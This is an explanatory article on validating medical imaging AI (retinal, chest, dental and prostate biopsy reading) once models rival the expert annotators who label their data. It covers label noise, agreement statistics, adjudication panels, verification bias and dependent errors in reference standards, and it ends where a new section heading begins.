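# How medical imaging and protein structure AI was validated after it outperformed its expert annotators

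## How a model can outperform the experts who labelled its data

Neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, now match and sometimes outperform the specialists who supplied or graded those examples, both in reading some medical images and in predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers usually test such a program by comparing its answers with those of experts, which works while the experts are clearly better. Once the program catches up, a disagreement may be the program's mistake or the experts', and the comparison alone cannot show which.

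Radiologists look for disease in images of the inside of the body, such as chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms (breast X-rays). Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, under a microscope or on a scanned slide, to decide, for instance, whether a biopsy contains cancer. In retinal screening, graders check photographs of the back of the eye, mostly for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. They grade each eye on a five-step scale from no disease to proliferative disease, in which fragile new vessels grow. In protein structure prediction, a program predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. The labels are shapes that biologists have measured by experiment, with X-rays or electron microscopes, rather than experts' opinions of images.

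### Basic measures

An annotator is a person, usually an expert, whose judgement of an image or case serves as a label for training or testing a model. A reference standard is the best available method of establishing the true answer for a case; AI researchers often call it the ground truth. In imaging, the reference standard is very often just another annotator's judgement. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of programs that detect apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the researchers scored the program against a human reading of the same image. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, argues that researchers should report agreement rather than accuracy unless the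 comparison is with a gold standard or with a proxy that closely tracks the clinical outcome.

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a condition that a reader or model flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it left unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, a reader who flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but more than half of the people flagged do not have the disease.

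Most models output a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher number than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A human reader who only answers yes or no appears on the same plot as a single point.

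Two graders will agree on many images by luck alone, particularly when most images are normal. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If p_o is the agreement that the graders reach and p_e the agreement that chance would produce, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Two graders who each flag 10% of images would agree by chance on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they agree on 90%, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.44 (0.08 / 0.18). For retinal graders, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites kappa values from 0.40 to 0.65.

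### Three routes past the annotator

**Averaging out mistakes.** Suppose three graders look at the same image, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6% of the time. With five such graders, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. A model that learns to give the majority's answer is therefore more accurate than any of the individual graders, even though it was trained only on their labels.

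A majority vote among graders can work even if they look at different images. A network that does well on new images has to give similar answers to images that look alike, and its answer is roughly the most common label among them, so the vote is across similar images instead of across graders of the same image.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Who Said What* that a network can be much more accurate than the labels it is trained on. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits for which the true labels are known, and changed each training label to a wrong digit with a probability of one half. They did this once, before training, so the network never saw the same image with different labels. Its error on clean test images rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, the error was still only 8.23%. The network could still learn the right digit because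 it remained the most common label. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, each wrong digit gets about 9% of the labels and the right one gets 20%. However, training on about 1,000 clean labels worked as well as training on 60,000 labels that were 80% wrong.

Doctors' mistakes are harder to overcome than random noise, and the second half of the paper deals with them. In 2017, researchers usually combined several doctors' opinions of a retinal photograph into one label and trained on that, but Guan and colleagues kept the opinions separate. They had 126,522 training photographs and a pool of 54 graders, all ophthalmologists or final-year trainees. Two graders gave a photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a grader who saw the same photograph again repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. The team built a network with 31 outputs, one for each of the 30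 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others, and trained each output to predict the grades that doctor or group would give. They then froze these simulated doctors and learned a weight for each. For each photograph, they took a weighted average of the simulated doctors whose real counterparts had not graded it, and adjusted the weights so that the average better predicted the opinions of the doctors who had. A simulated doctor that was as accurate as the others but made different mistakes tended to receive a higher weight.

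Three retina specialists graded the 3,547 test photographs, discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The network trained on average opinions chose the wrong grade, out of five, 23.83% of the time. Averaging the predictions of the 31 simulated doctors reduced this to 21.86%, and weighting them reduced it to 20.58%. Weights that varied from photograph to photograph did no better (20.63%). Using a record of who gave which label therefore lowered the error rate by about three percentage points on this task. These results compare training methods and don't show whether the network graded better than the doctors did.

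For the stronger claim there is now a definition. In *Transcendence* (2024), a model transcends its sources when it scores higher than the best single expert behind its data, which is a harder test than beating the average one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tried this out on invented facts. They built a web of fictional entities, gave each simulated expert a copy in which some share of the facts was wrong, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. It managed this only when it always gave its most probable answer. When it drew its answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as good as one expert. (Safety researchers study a related effect, with a weaker model as the teacher,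 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation.)

A model can outperform its labellers in this way only if they make different mistakes. If two of the three graders in the first example always make the same mistakes, they outvote the third whenever they are wrong, and the majority vote is right 80% of the time, no better than any one grader. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who do not know a subject tend to share misconceptions about it. They say this problem is partly offset if people write more about what they know well, because better-informed answers then become more common in the data and a model can learn them without relying on errors to cancel out.

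A model can also outperform experts by learning from labels that come from a more accurate source than the images the experts read. In a series of human cadaver jaws that Alkhattab and Bokhary review, researchers checked dental images against the tissue itself. A single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the inflamed root tips, while cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, revealed 89%. A developer can train a program on the X-rays but take the labels from the scans. The program then has correct labels for many cases that a dentist with only the X-ray would get wrong, and it may learn to recognize faint signs of disease in those X-rays. It may also find nothing, because some X-rays may not contain any such signs. Few developers have tried this. Only six of the 44 dental studies had an independent reference suited to detecting disease that was present at the time.

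Protein structure prediction programs routinely learn from structures that experimenters have measured, rather than from biologists' guesses based on the sequence.

**Using signals that people do not see.** The best-known case is a study by Poplin and colleagues, which *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* reviews. From a photograph of the retina, their network told men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age with an average error of at most 3.3 years. It did less well on smoking (AUC 0.71) and major cardiovascular events (0.70). Eye doctors do not ordinarily read a person's sex from such a photograph, and no annotator could have supplied that label by looking at the image. The label was a fact about the patient. Models mostly learn hidden signals like this when they also have a better source of labels.

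Conversely, a model that learns to copy human readers can learn to discard signs of disease that they miss. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite work in which texture measurements separated healthy regions of an X-ray from regions that looked normal on the X-ray but had a lesion on CT, so the pixels contained some trace of the missed lesions. Even when a hidden signal raises a model's score, the score doesn't show whether the signal comes from the disease or only from how the data was collected.

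### Why agreement with experts stops working as a score

Take a yes/no question, a model that is right with probability p, and a reference that is right with probability q, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq. They also agree when both are wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. So

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

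A model that is 95% accurate scores 86% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10) when graded against a reference that is 90% accurate. A perfect model scores 90%, because it disagrees with the reference wherever the reference is wrong. Over 1,000 cases, the 95% accurate model disagrees with the reference 140 times and is right in 95 of those cases.

A human expert who is 90% accurate may share half of the reference's mistakes. Over 1,000 cases, the expert and the reference each get 100 wrong, and 50 of these are the same cases. They disagree on the other 50 that each gets wrong, 100 cases in all, so the expert scores 90%. Measured against this reference, the expert scores higher than a model that makes half as many errors, and the same as a perfect model.

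If the mistakes really were independent, the true accuracy could be calculated from the score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for human checkers who accept right answers at a rate s and wrong ones at a rate a: the true accuracy is (score − a) / (s − a). Here s is 0.90 and a is 0.10, so the model's score of 86% corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%. The same formula gives the expert with the shared mistakes an accuracy of 100%.

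| Who answers | True accuracy | Score against a 90% accurate reference | Accuracy after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, independent mistakes | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Expert who shares half of the reference's mistakes | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, independent mistakes | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 90% | 100% |

A model can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, contrary to an old rule of thumb. In the top row, two independent experts with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of cases, while the model with 95% accuracy agrees with either of them on 86%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the rule by simulating two noisy annotators who each labelled half of a training set. They fitted a simple model to the labels and repeated the process 100 times. The annotators agreed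 with each other at a kappa of 0.16 on average, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The annotators labelled borderline cases inconsistently, while the model always gave the more likely label. The model lost its advantage when Richie and colleagues withheld enough of the information the annotators used.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) describe a test of whether a model is more accurate than its average annotator that needs no true labels. They derive an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy, which is the square root of the average agreement between pairs. This limit holds if one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. They also derive a lower limit on the model's accuracy, which is its agreement with the annotators' majority vote. The model passes if its lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit.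 For a large panel of independent graders who are each 90% accurate, the upper limit is the square root of 0.82, or about 90.6%. The panel's majority vote is almost always right, so a model that is 95% accurate agrees with it close to 95% of the time and passes. Xu and colleagues concluded that several models for judging the sentiment of a text, or whether one sentence follows from another, had probably already passed.

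The floor depends on the assumption that, when the panel's vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. For a yes/no question, this means the model gets at least half of the panel's mistakes right. A model that learned from labels by the same panel, or by people with the same training, is especially likely to violate this assumption, and nobody can check it without the true answers.

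Medical statisticians studied this problem before AI made it pressing. In *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed that a test can look worse than it is even when it shares mistakes with the reference. In one of their examples, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their mistakes overlap moderately. The test's measured sensitivity is then too low where the disease is rare and too high where it is common, because it is the share of people flagged by the reference whom the test also flags. If 50 people in 1,000 are ill, the reference flags 40 of them along with 190 healthy people, and each of those healthy people whom the test correctly clears counts as a missed case. Where nearly everyone the reference flags is ill, the shared mistakes have the larger effect and raise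 the measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference misses half of all patients but never flags a healthy person. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if its misses are independent of the reference's, and 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among the ill.

Standard corrections do not make the comparison reliable. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated dependent errors and found that every correction method did poorly, as one would expect of methods that assume independence. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025) instead calculates only the lowest and highest possible scores, by assuming that the mistakes of model and reference overlap as little or as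 much as they can. Against a 90% accurate reference, the 95% accurate model could score from 85% to 95%, and a 90% accurate expert from 80% to 100%. These ranges overlap so much that the scores cannot rank the two.

A flawed reference often biases the results of two tests almost equally. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This can easily happen when a model is compared with a human and other humans provide the reference labels. The human may make the same errors as the labellers, which favours the human, or the model may have learned those errors from the labellers' colleagues, which favours the model.

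Alkhattab and Bokhary estimate the worst case for dental X-rays. If a program only reproduced its readers' labels, and the readers caught 27% of the disease, a reported sensitivity of 90% would correspond to a true sensitivity of about 26% (0.90 × 0.27, plus a little for false alarms that happen to land on real lesions). They present this as a scenario rather than a correction, because labels made from the same image cannot show whether a program misses the same disease as the readers or finds some of what they missed. Their one real example suggests that such labels may inflate sensitivity. A commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with two people who had read the same 20 X-rays. In another study, which used 334 X-rays and blinded readings of CT scans as the reference, its sensitivity was 47.9%, and that of clinicians was 65.3%. The two studies also differed in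 size and patients, so the labels may not account for all of the drop.

### Scores when the experts disagree

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (January 2026), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues argue that some reports of AI matching doctors result from unclear cases, on which experts disagree and no score could distinguish a good reader from a bad one.

They treat each case as the toss of a biased coin, with a panel's majority vote as the reference. They assume that if three out of five doctors call an X-ray positive, the next doctor will also call it positive with a probability of 0.6. A competent doctor should therefore score about 60% on such cases, and somebody who guesses scores 50%. On 100 of these cases, the competent doctor's chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000. Where nine doctors in ten agree, that chance is 99%. In their view, having a senior adjudicator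 break the tie does not change this, because another adjudicator might have broken it the other way.

Rare conditions lower F1 even further. F1 is a popular measure, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged cases that really have the condition). If 1% of cases are positive and doctors follow the majority 90% of the time, the expected F1 is only 0.15, even though the doctors agree well.

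Elangovan and colleagues tested the argument on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. Five radiologists had set the reference by majority. Three other radiologists competed with four general-purpose models of the time, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, which newer versions have since replaced. The F1 scores for two of the findings show the pattern:

| Finding and X-rays | Three radiologists (average) | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
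|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, all 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Enlarged heart, panel split 3 to 2 (142) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Enlarged heart, panel unanimous (162) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Support devices, all 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Support devices, panel split 3 to 2 (50) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support devices, panel unanimous (345) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Over all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 appears to match the radiologists at spotting an enlarged heart, but where the panel was unanimous, its score was half theirs. This is the paper's most striking contrast and also one of its weakest, because only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays (3.7%) were positive. In plain accuracy, the gap was 98% to 91%. The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is much more reliable because it rests on 345 unanimous X-rays, nearly half of them positive. The gap there was 22 points,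 and it disappeared where the panel split. Relying on split cases could also rank two models in the wrong order, since Gemini 2.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 on them, while Gemini 3 was clearly better on the unanimous ones.

The team repeated the analysis on about 200,000 published mammogram readings, and the accuracy gap between human and model again widened as agreement among readers increased, from 25 points to 42. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team had no independent radiologist's reading and simulated one by drawing from the same labels that made up the reference. A reader simulated this way always scores 100% on unanimous cases.

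They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement among the annotators, with the number of annotators, the number of cases and the share of positives at each level. They consider this essential wherever experts themselves score low, and for yes/no tasks they would draw no conclusion from an overall score below 80% alone. Reporting results this way takes little extra work if several people have labelled each case, but it is impossible with only one label per case.

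The coin-toss model wrongly implies that every reader, human or machine, should expect to score 60% on cases with 60% agreement. If 60% of all radiologists would call an X-ray positive, a panel of five returns a positive majority 68% of the time. A model that always calls that X-ray positive scores 68%, while a radiologist who calls it positive six times in ten scores 54%. This is the advantage of consistency that Richie and colleagues found. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that chance could explain that result, which is hard to accept because it is an average over 100 simulated datasets. In the chest X-rays, however, the two models in the table scored close to 60% on the split cases for both findings.

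A larger difficulty is that five people can agree on what an image shows and all be wrong, as the dental X-rays show. A model that catches what they all missed is then scored as wrong, in the group of cases that the paper recommends trusting most. A model better than the experts would have most to contribute in the cases where they disagree, but counting votes cannot show whether it does.

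## Checking against panels of experts

The majority can be wrong, so many research teams ask the experts to discuss the images they disagree on. Several specialists first grade every image independently, and a majority vote may provide a provisional label. Where the grades differ, the specialists re-examine the image, now able to see one another's grades and comments, until they agree or a senior colleague decides. This last stage, which medical researchers call adjudication, takes much more of the specialists' time than a vote.

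### What discussion adds to a vote

Krause and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured the difference in retinal screening. Three retina specialists each graded 1,958 photographs alone, then met to discuss every image they disagreed on. Three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs but did not join the discussion. The table compares everyone's grades with the specialists' final consensus on the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, counting moderate retinopathy or worse as positive.

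| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, each alone | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Retina specialists, majority vote | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, each alone | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Neural network | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The consensus classed 210 photographs as positive. The specialists' majority vote had missed 25 of them, including 22 in which the majority had seen no disease. Discussion changed 113 grades and raised 97 of them, as one would expect if one specialist had often noticed a small lesion that the other two overlooked.

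A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 involved disagreement over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists' grade was too high. Dust on a camera lens leaves the same spot on many photographs and can fool several graders at once. Voting does not correct errors that graders share in this way, but a colleague who recognises the spot can point out the mistake.

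Some of the disagreements came from gaps in the official scale rather than from mistakes. The scale did not settle, for instance, whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe, so the specialists agreed on sharper definitions as they went. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. The consensus is therefore partly a convention among three people, and the ophthalmologists were marked down when their grades did not fit definitions they had never seen.

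The specialists' scores are also hard to interpret, because the specialists were scored against a reference they had helped to write. One specialist agreed with the reference much more closely than the others did, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 against 0.82 and 0.80. (Weighted kappa is for ordered grades and penalises each disagreement by the square of the number of steps between the two grades.) That specialist may have been the best grader or the most persuasive one, and the figures fit either explanation. The panel discussed only the images on which its members had differed, so any lesion that all three overlooked stayed out of the reference.

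Because adjudication is slow, Krause and colleagues used it sparingly in building the network. They trained it on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose between versions of it. Measured against the consensus, the new network's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an older network. They attribute much of the improvement to the adjudicated set, but the new network also had more training data, a newer design and higher-resolution input images (779 pixels across instead of 299), and the study did not separate these effects.

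The paper has better evidence that adjudicated labels help developers recognise an improvement. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the lower image resolution and about seven at the higher one. For detecting mild disease or worse, the higher resolution raised the AUC by only about 0.01 when the reference was the specialists' majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was the adjudicated consensus. The majority vote had probably missed many of the same microaneurysms as the lower-resolution network, so finding them did little to raise the AUC measured against that vote.

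### When the panel reviews only some of the images

Larger studies cannot send every image to a panel. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested the same network on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. They compared it with the programme's 13 graders, one from each health region, who included ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians. Retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States set the reference grades, with one pair grading retinopathy and another grading swelling at the centre of the retina. The members of each pair first graded alone, then took turns revising their grades after seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after three gradings each, a senior specialist decided.

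The network caught 96.8% of cases of moderate retinopathy or worse, compared with 73.4% for the regional graders. Its specificity was 95.6%, compared with 98.0% for the graders. But the specialists had reviewed only the photographs on which the network and the grader disagreed about whether retinopathy was at least moderate, plus 5% of those on which they agreed. For the remaining photographs, the agreed grade counted as correct, so cases that both had missed counted as healthy. This is a form of verification bias, which arises when only some cases get the test used to establish the correct diagnosis.

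Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the 5% sample to estimate how much errors in the agreed grades had affected the results. The specialists overturned about 4% of the agreed grades in the sample. Extrapolating these corrections to all the photographs lowers the network's estimated sensitivity to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%. The network's lead is about as large as before, but it misses 14% of disease instead of 3%.

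In a Chinese programme, a similar exercise moved the score in the opposite direction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, ran an algorithm on 736,083 photographs that certified graders had already labelled. Its sensitivity was 79.6%, compared with 92.5% for an earlier version in the laboratory. Ophthalmologists who could not see the earlier grades then reviewed a random sample of the disagreements. Of 880 photographs the graders had called diseased and the algorithm had cleared, they judged 560 healthy, many of which showed severe short-sightedness or looked normal. Of 2,710 the graders had cleared and the algorithm had flagged, they judged 140 diseased, often with laser scars from earlier treatment that the graders had overlooked.

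Wang and colleagues applied these rates to the whole collection. They estimated that 1.2% of the labels were wrong, and that correcting them raises the algorithm's sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%. This small share of errors has a large effect because disease is rare. Only 45,740 photographs were labeled positive, and the algorithm had apparently missed 9,339 of them. If 64% of those misses were healthy eyes, most of the apparent failures were labeling errors.

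However, the correction can change labels only in the algorithm's favour, because it covers only disagreements. Wang and colleagues also checked some of the photographs on which both sides agreed, but left the errors they found out of the calculation. Five of 200 that both sides had called diseased were healthy, and one of 1,000 that both had cleared was diseased. Including these error rates lowers the corrected sensitivity to about 90.5%. One error in 1,000 also gives only a rough estimate of how many of the 632,457 photographs cleared by both sides were diseased. If the true rate were 0.4%, which the sample does not rule out, the sensitivity would be about 87%.

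Reviewers can also favour the algorithm if they know its output. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, the doctors who settled disagreements could see both the radiologist's report and the software's output. The Chinese study used a safer design, in which the ophthalmologists saw neither of the earlier grades.

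### A screening programme's own grades as the reference

In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) tested eight commercial systems without convening a special panel. They ran the systems on 1.2 million photographs from about 200,000 screening visits in North East London. They had invited 25 vendors, and these eight systems came from those that chose to take part. None of the systems had been trained on the screening programme's photographs, and the vendors had no access to the grades.

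The reference was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye. A first grader examines every patient's photographs. More senior graders then regrade the photographs of everyone in whom the first grader found any retinopathy, and of 10% of the others. The programme refers patients with moderate or worse retinopathy and those with maculopathy, which is damage near the centre of the retina.

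| Final human grade | Share of visits flagged, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|
| Proliferative | 95.8% to 99.5% |
| Moderate to severe | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| Mild, with maculopathy | 79.5% to 98.3% |
| All referable disease | 83.7% to 98.7% |
| Mild, without maculopathy (not referable) | 44.1% to 96.6% |
| No retinopathy | 4.3% to 61.4% |

High sensitivity sometimes came with many false alarms. NEC's system flagged 98.7% of referable disease but also 61.4% of visits with no retinopathy. EyeArt flagged almost as much referable disease (98.2%) but only 26.4% of visits with no retinopathy. MONA's figures were 84.2% and 4.3%.

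This evidence is useful to a health service that wants software to clear low-risk patients. All eight systems were tested on the same patients against the same reference, and the results show how often each would miss serious disease that the programme now detects. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did at least as well as first-round human graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, and that they could cut human grading by 26% to 77%.

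The reference cannot show whether a system finds disease that the graders miss. Nine in ten patients cleared by the first grader get no second review, so some of the systems' apparent false alarms may be real disease. A masked panel could have reviewed a sample of these alarms, as in the Chinese study, where about 5% of them turned out to be correct.

Selective checking also makes the first graders look more accurate than they are, as Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge. They are still confident that these graders rarely miss proliferative disease, because the first graders had marked for referral 96.4% of the patients whose final grade was active proliferative retinopathy. But a patient whom a first grader had wrongly cleared would usually have kept that grade and been left out of this calculation.

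### Whether a second panel would agree

A consensus among three people is little evidence of what three others would have decided. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* by giving 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals to two separate panels. Six radiologists from a pool of nine read each X-ray, three on each panel. Each radiologist first worked alone. The members of each panel then discussed their disagreements anonymously in writing for up to two rounds and settled any that remained by vote.

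The table shows the agreement between one reader from each side, then between the two panels under three ways of combining their readings. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
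| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy areas of lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Voting helped with every finding, but discussion improved substantially on the vote only for fractures and oedema. Fractures are easy to miss, but once one reader had pointed one out, the others nearly always accepted it, so believing any reader who reports a fracture works as well as discussion. With oedema, readers see the same faint haze but differ over how much of it counts, and discussion helped them use more similar thresholds. For nodules, discussion slightly lowered the agreement between panels, because one panel became more inclined to answer "possibly".

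Discussion within each panel settled 88% of disagreements in two rounds, which makes the labels look more certain than they are. For one possible pneumothorax, one panel decided it was present and the other decided it was absent. After discussion, one panel still reported between 25 and 66 more positive X-rays than the other for every finding except fractures. The same model would seem to raise more false alarms when tested against the panel that reported fewer positives.

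Discussion also carries the risk that the group will follow its most senior or confident member, so Duggan and colleagues kept the readers anonymous. In one case, discussion worked as it should when a lone dissenter persuaded the other two that a heart was enlarged by measuring it against the width of the chest. But the study had no face-to-face panel for comparison, so it cannot show how much anonymity helped.

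The researchers had no CT scans of the patients, so these figures measure only whether panels agree with each other. A nodule that all six radiologists missed counts as agreement.

### Grading prostate cancer

Pathologists grade prostate biopsies by the Gleason system, which classifies tumour tissue by its growth pattern. The two main patterns give a score, which places the biopsy in one of five grade groups. Doctors use the grade to decide whether to treat a cancer or only monitor it, but pathologists often disagree on the grade. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) cites kappa values from 0.30 to 0.70 for their agreement.

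The largest competition in this field was PANDA, which 1,290 developers entered in 2020. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues report the results in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (2022). Entrants trained their algorithms on 10,616 Dutch and Swedish biopsies, most of which only one pathologist had graded. The organisers then tested 15 selected algorithms on biopsies the entrants had never seen. Panels of uropathologists, who specialise in this kind of tissue, set most of the test grades. In the American test set, two uropathologists from a panel of six graded each biopsy, and a third reviewed it if they disagreed. The uropathologists could also consult stains that help identify tumour.

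| Test biopsies | Algorithms' weighted kappa with the panel | General pathologists' weighted kappa with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 70 Dutch biopsies, 13 pathologists from eight countries | 0.876 | 0.765 |
| 237 American biopsies, 20 American pathologists | 0.828 | 0.820 |

The algorithms clearly beat the general pathologists on the Dutch biopsies and tied with them on the American ones. On the American biopsies, the algorithms missed fewer cancers (1.9% on average, against 7.3% for the pathologists), but a representative algorithm wrongly flagged 25% of benign biopsies, against 5% for a representative pathologist. The difference in missed cancers is more credible because the panel used the stains as well as the ordinary slides.

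Bulten and colleagues also had European and American specialists grade some of each other's biopsies. The majority votes agreed with the local reference grades at a weighted kappa of about 0.94, so these specialists applied the Gleason rules in much the same way on both continents.

A single uropathologist graded both the Swedish training biopsies and a second outside test set, from Stockholm, so algorithms could score well on that set by learning one person's grading habits. The results do not suggest a large effect, because the average kappa was 0.868 on the Stockholm set and 0.862 on the full American set. Several teams also used their models to discard or relabel training biopsies whose grades looked wrong. This did not compromise the test, because pathologists set the test grades without using the models.

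The choice of panel members can also affect how well a model scores. In *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, two uropathologists and two general pathologists graded 425 biopsies. The uropathologists agreed with the consensus of all four at weighted kappas of 0.90 and 0.91, and the general pathologists at 0.71 and 0.65. A model that grades like a uropathologist would therefore score well against this consensus, but might score worse against a consensus of general pathologists alone.

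Mulliqi and colleagues are now planning a larger validation across several European countries. They expect the local pathologists at each hospital to grade somewhat differently, so they have one lead pathologist regrade a sample from every hospital. If the model does worse at one hospital, the regraded sample helps to show whether the slides or the local grading habits are responsible. The lead pathologist, a uropathologist, also graded the Swedish biopsies for PANDA, so the common reference is consistent but misses whatever that person tends to miss.

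*The PAR dataset*, a collection of 339 biopsy slides from the Middle East, instead keeps the independent grades of up to three pathologists without reconciling them. Users have no single answer to score against, but they can report results separately for clear and disputed slides, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend.

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared a newer system with the consensus of 11 pathologists, a harder test than comparing it with individual doctors. Two specialists set the reference for 150 slides. The system found all 109 cancers and cleared 38 of the 41 benign slides. The consensus found 107 cancers and cleared 39 benign slides. Because the results differed by just one or two slides, the study shows only that the system detects cancer about as well as the group.

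Agreement was lower in routine work. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* found a kappa of 0.5 between the software and the reporting pathologists at one hospital site and 0.4 at another. The study's own pathologists had agreed with one another at 0.63 in a baseline exercise. These kappas apparently give no credit for near misses, so they are not comparable with PANDA's. They also cannot show whether the software or the pathologists graded better.

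Even a perfect panel could establish only a biopsy's correct grade under the Gleason rules. Doctors use the grade because it helps predict how a cancer will behave, but Bulten and colleagues did not compare the algorithms' grades with prostates later removed by surgery or with patients' outcomes.

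## Checking against a stronger test, the full medical record or the patient

A panel can only find what at least one member can see in the image. A stronger reference uses information that neither the model nor the experts it is compared with had, such as an antibody stain, a wider photograph or the patient's later records. It can therefore reveal mistakes by either the model or the experts.

A more accurate reference also limits the harm done by shared mistakes. If the reference is wrong in 1% of cases, a reader's score can differ from their true accuracy by at most one percentage point, however many mistakes they share with the reference. The 95% accurate model from the earlier example would score between 94% and 96%, and the 90% accurate expert between 89% and 91%. Those ranges overlapped when the reference was 90% accurate. The scores rank two readers correctly if the reference's error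 rate is less than half the gap between their true accuracies.

### Another test on the same tissue

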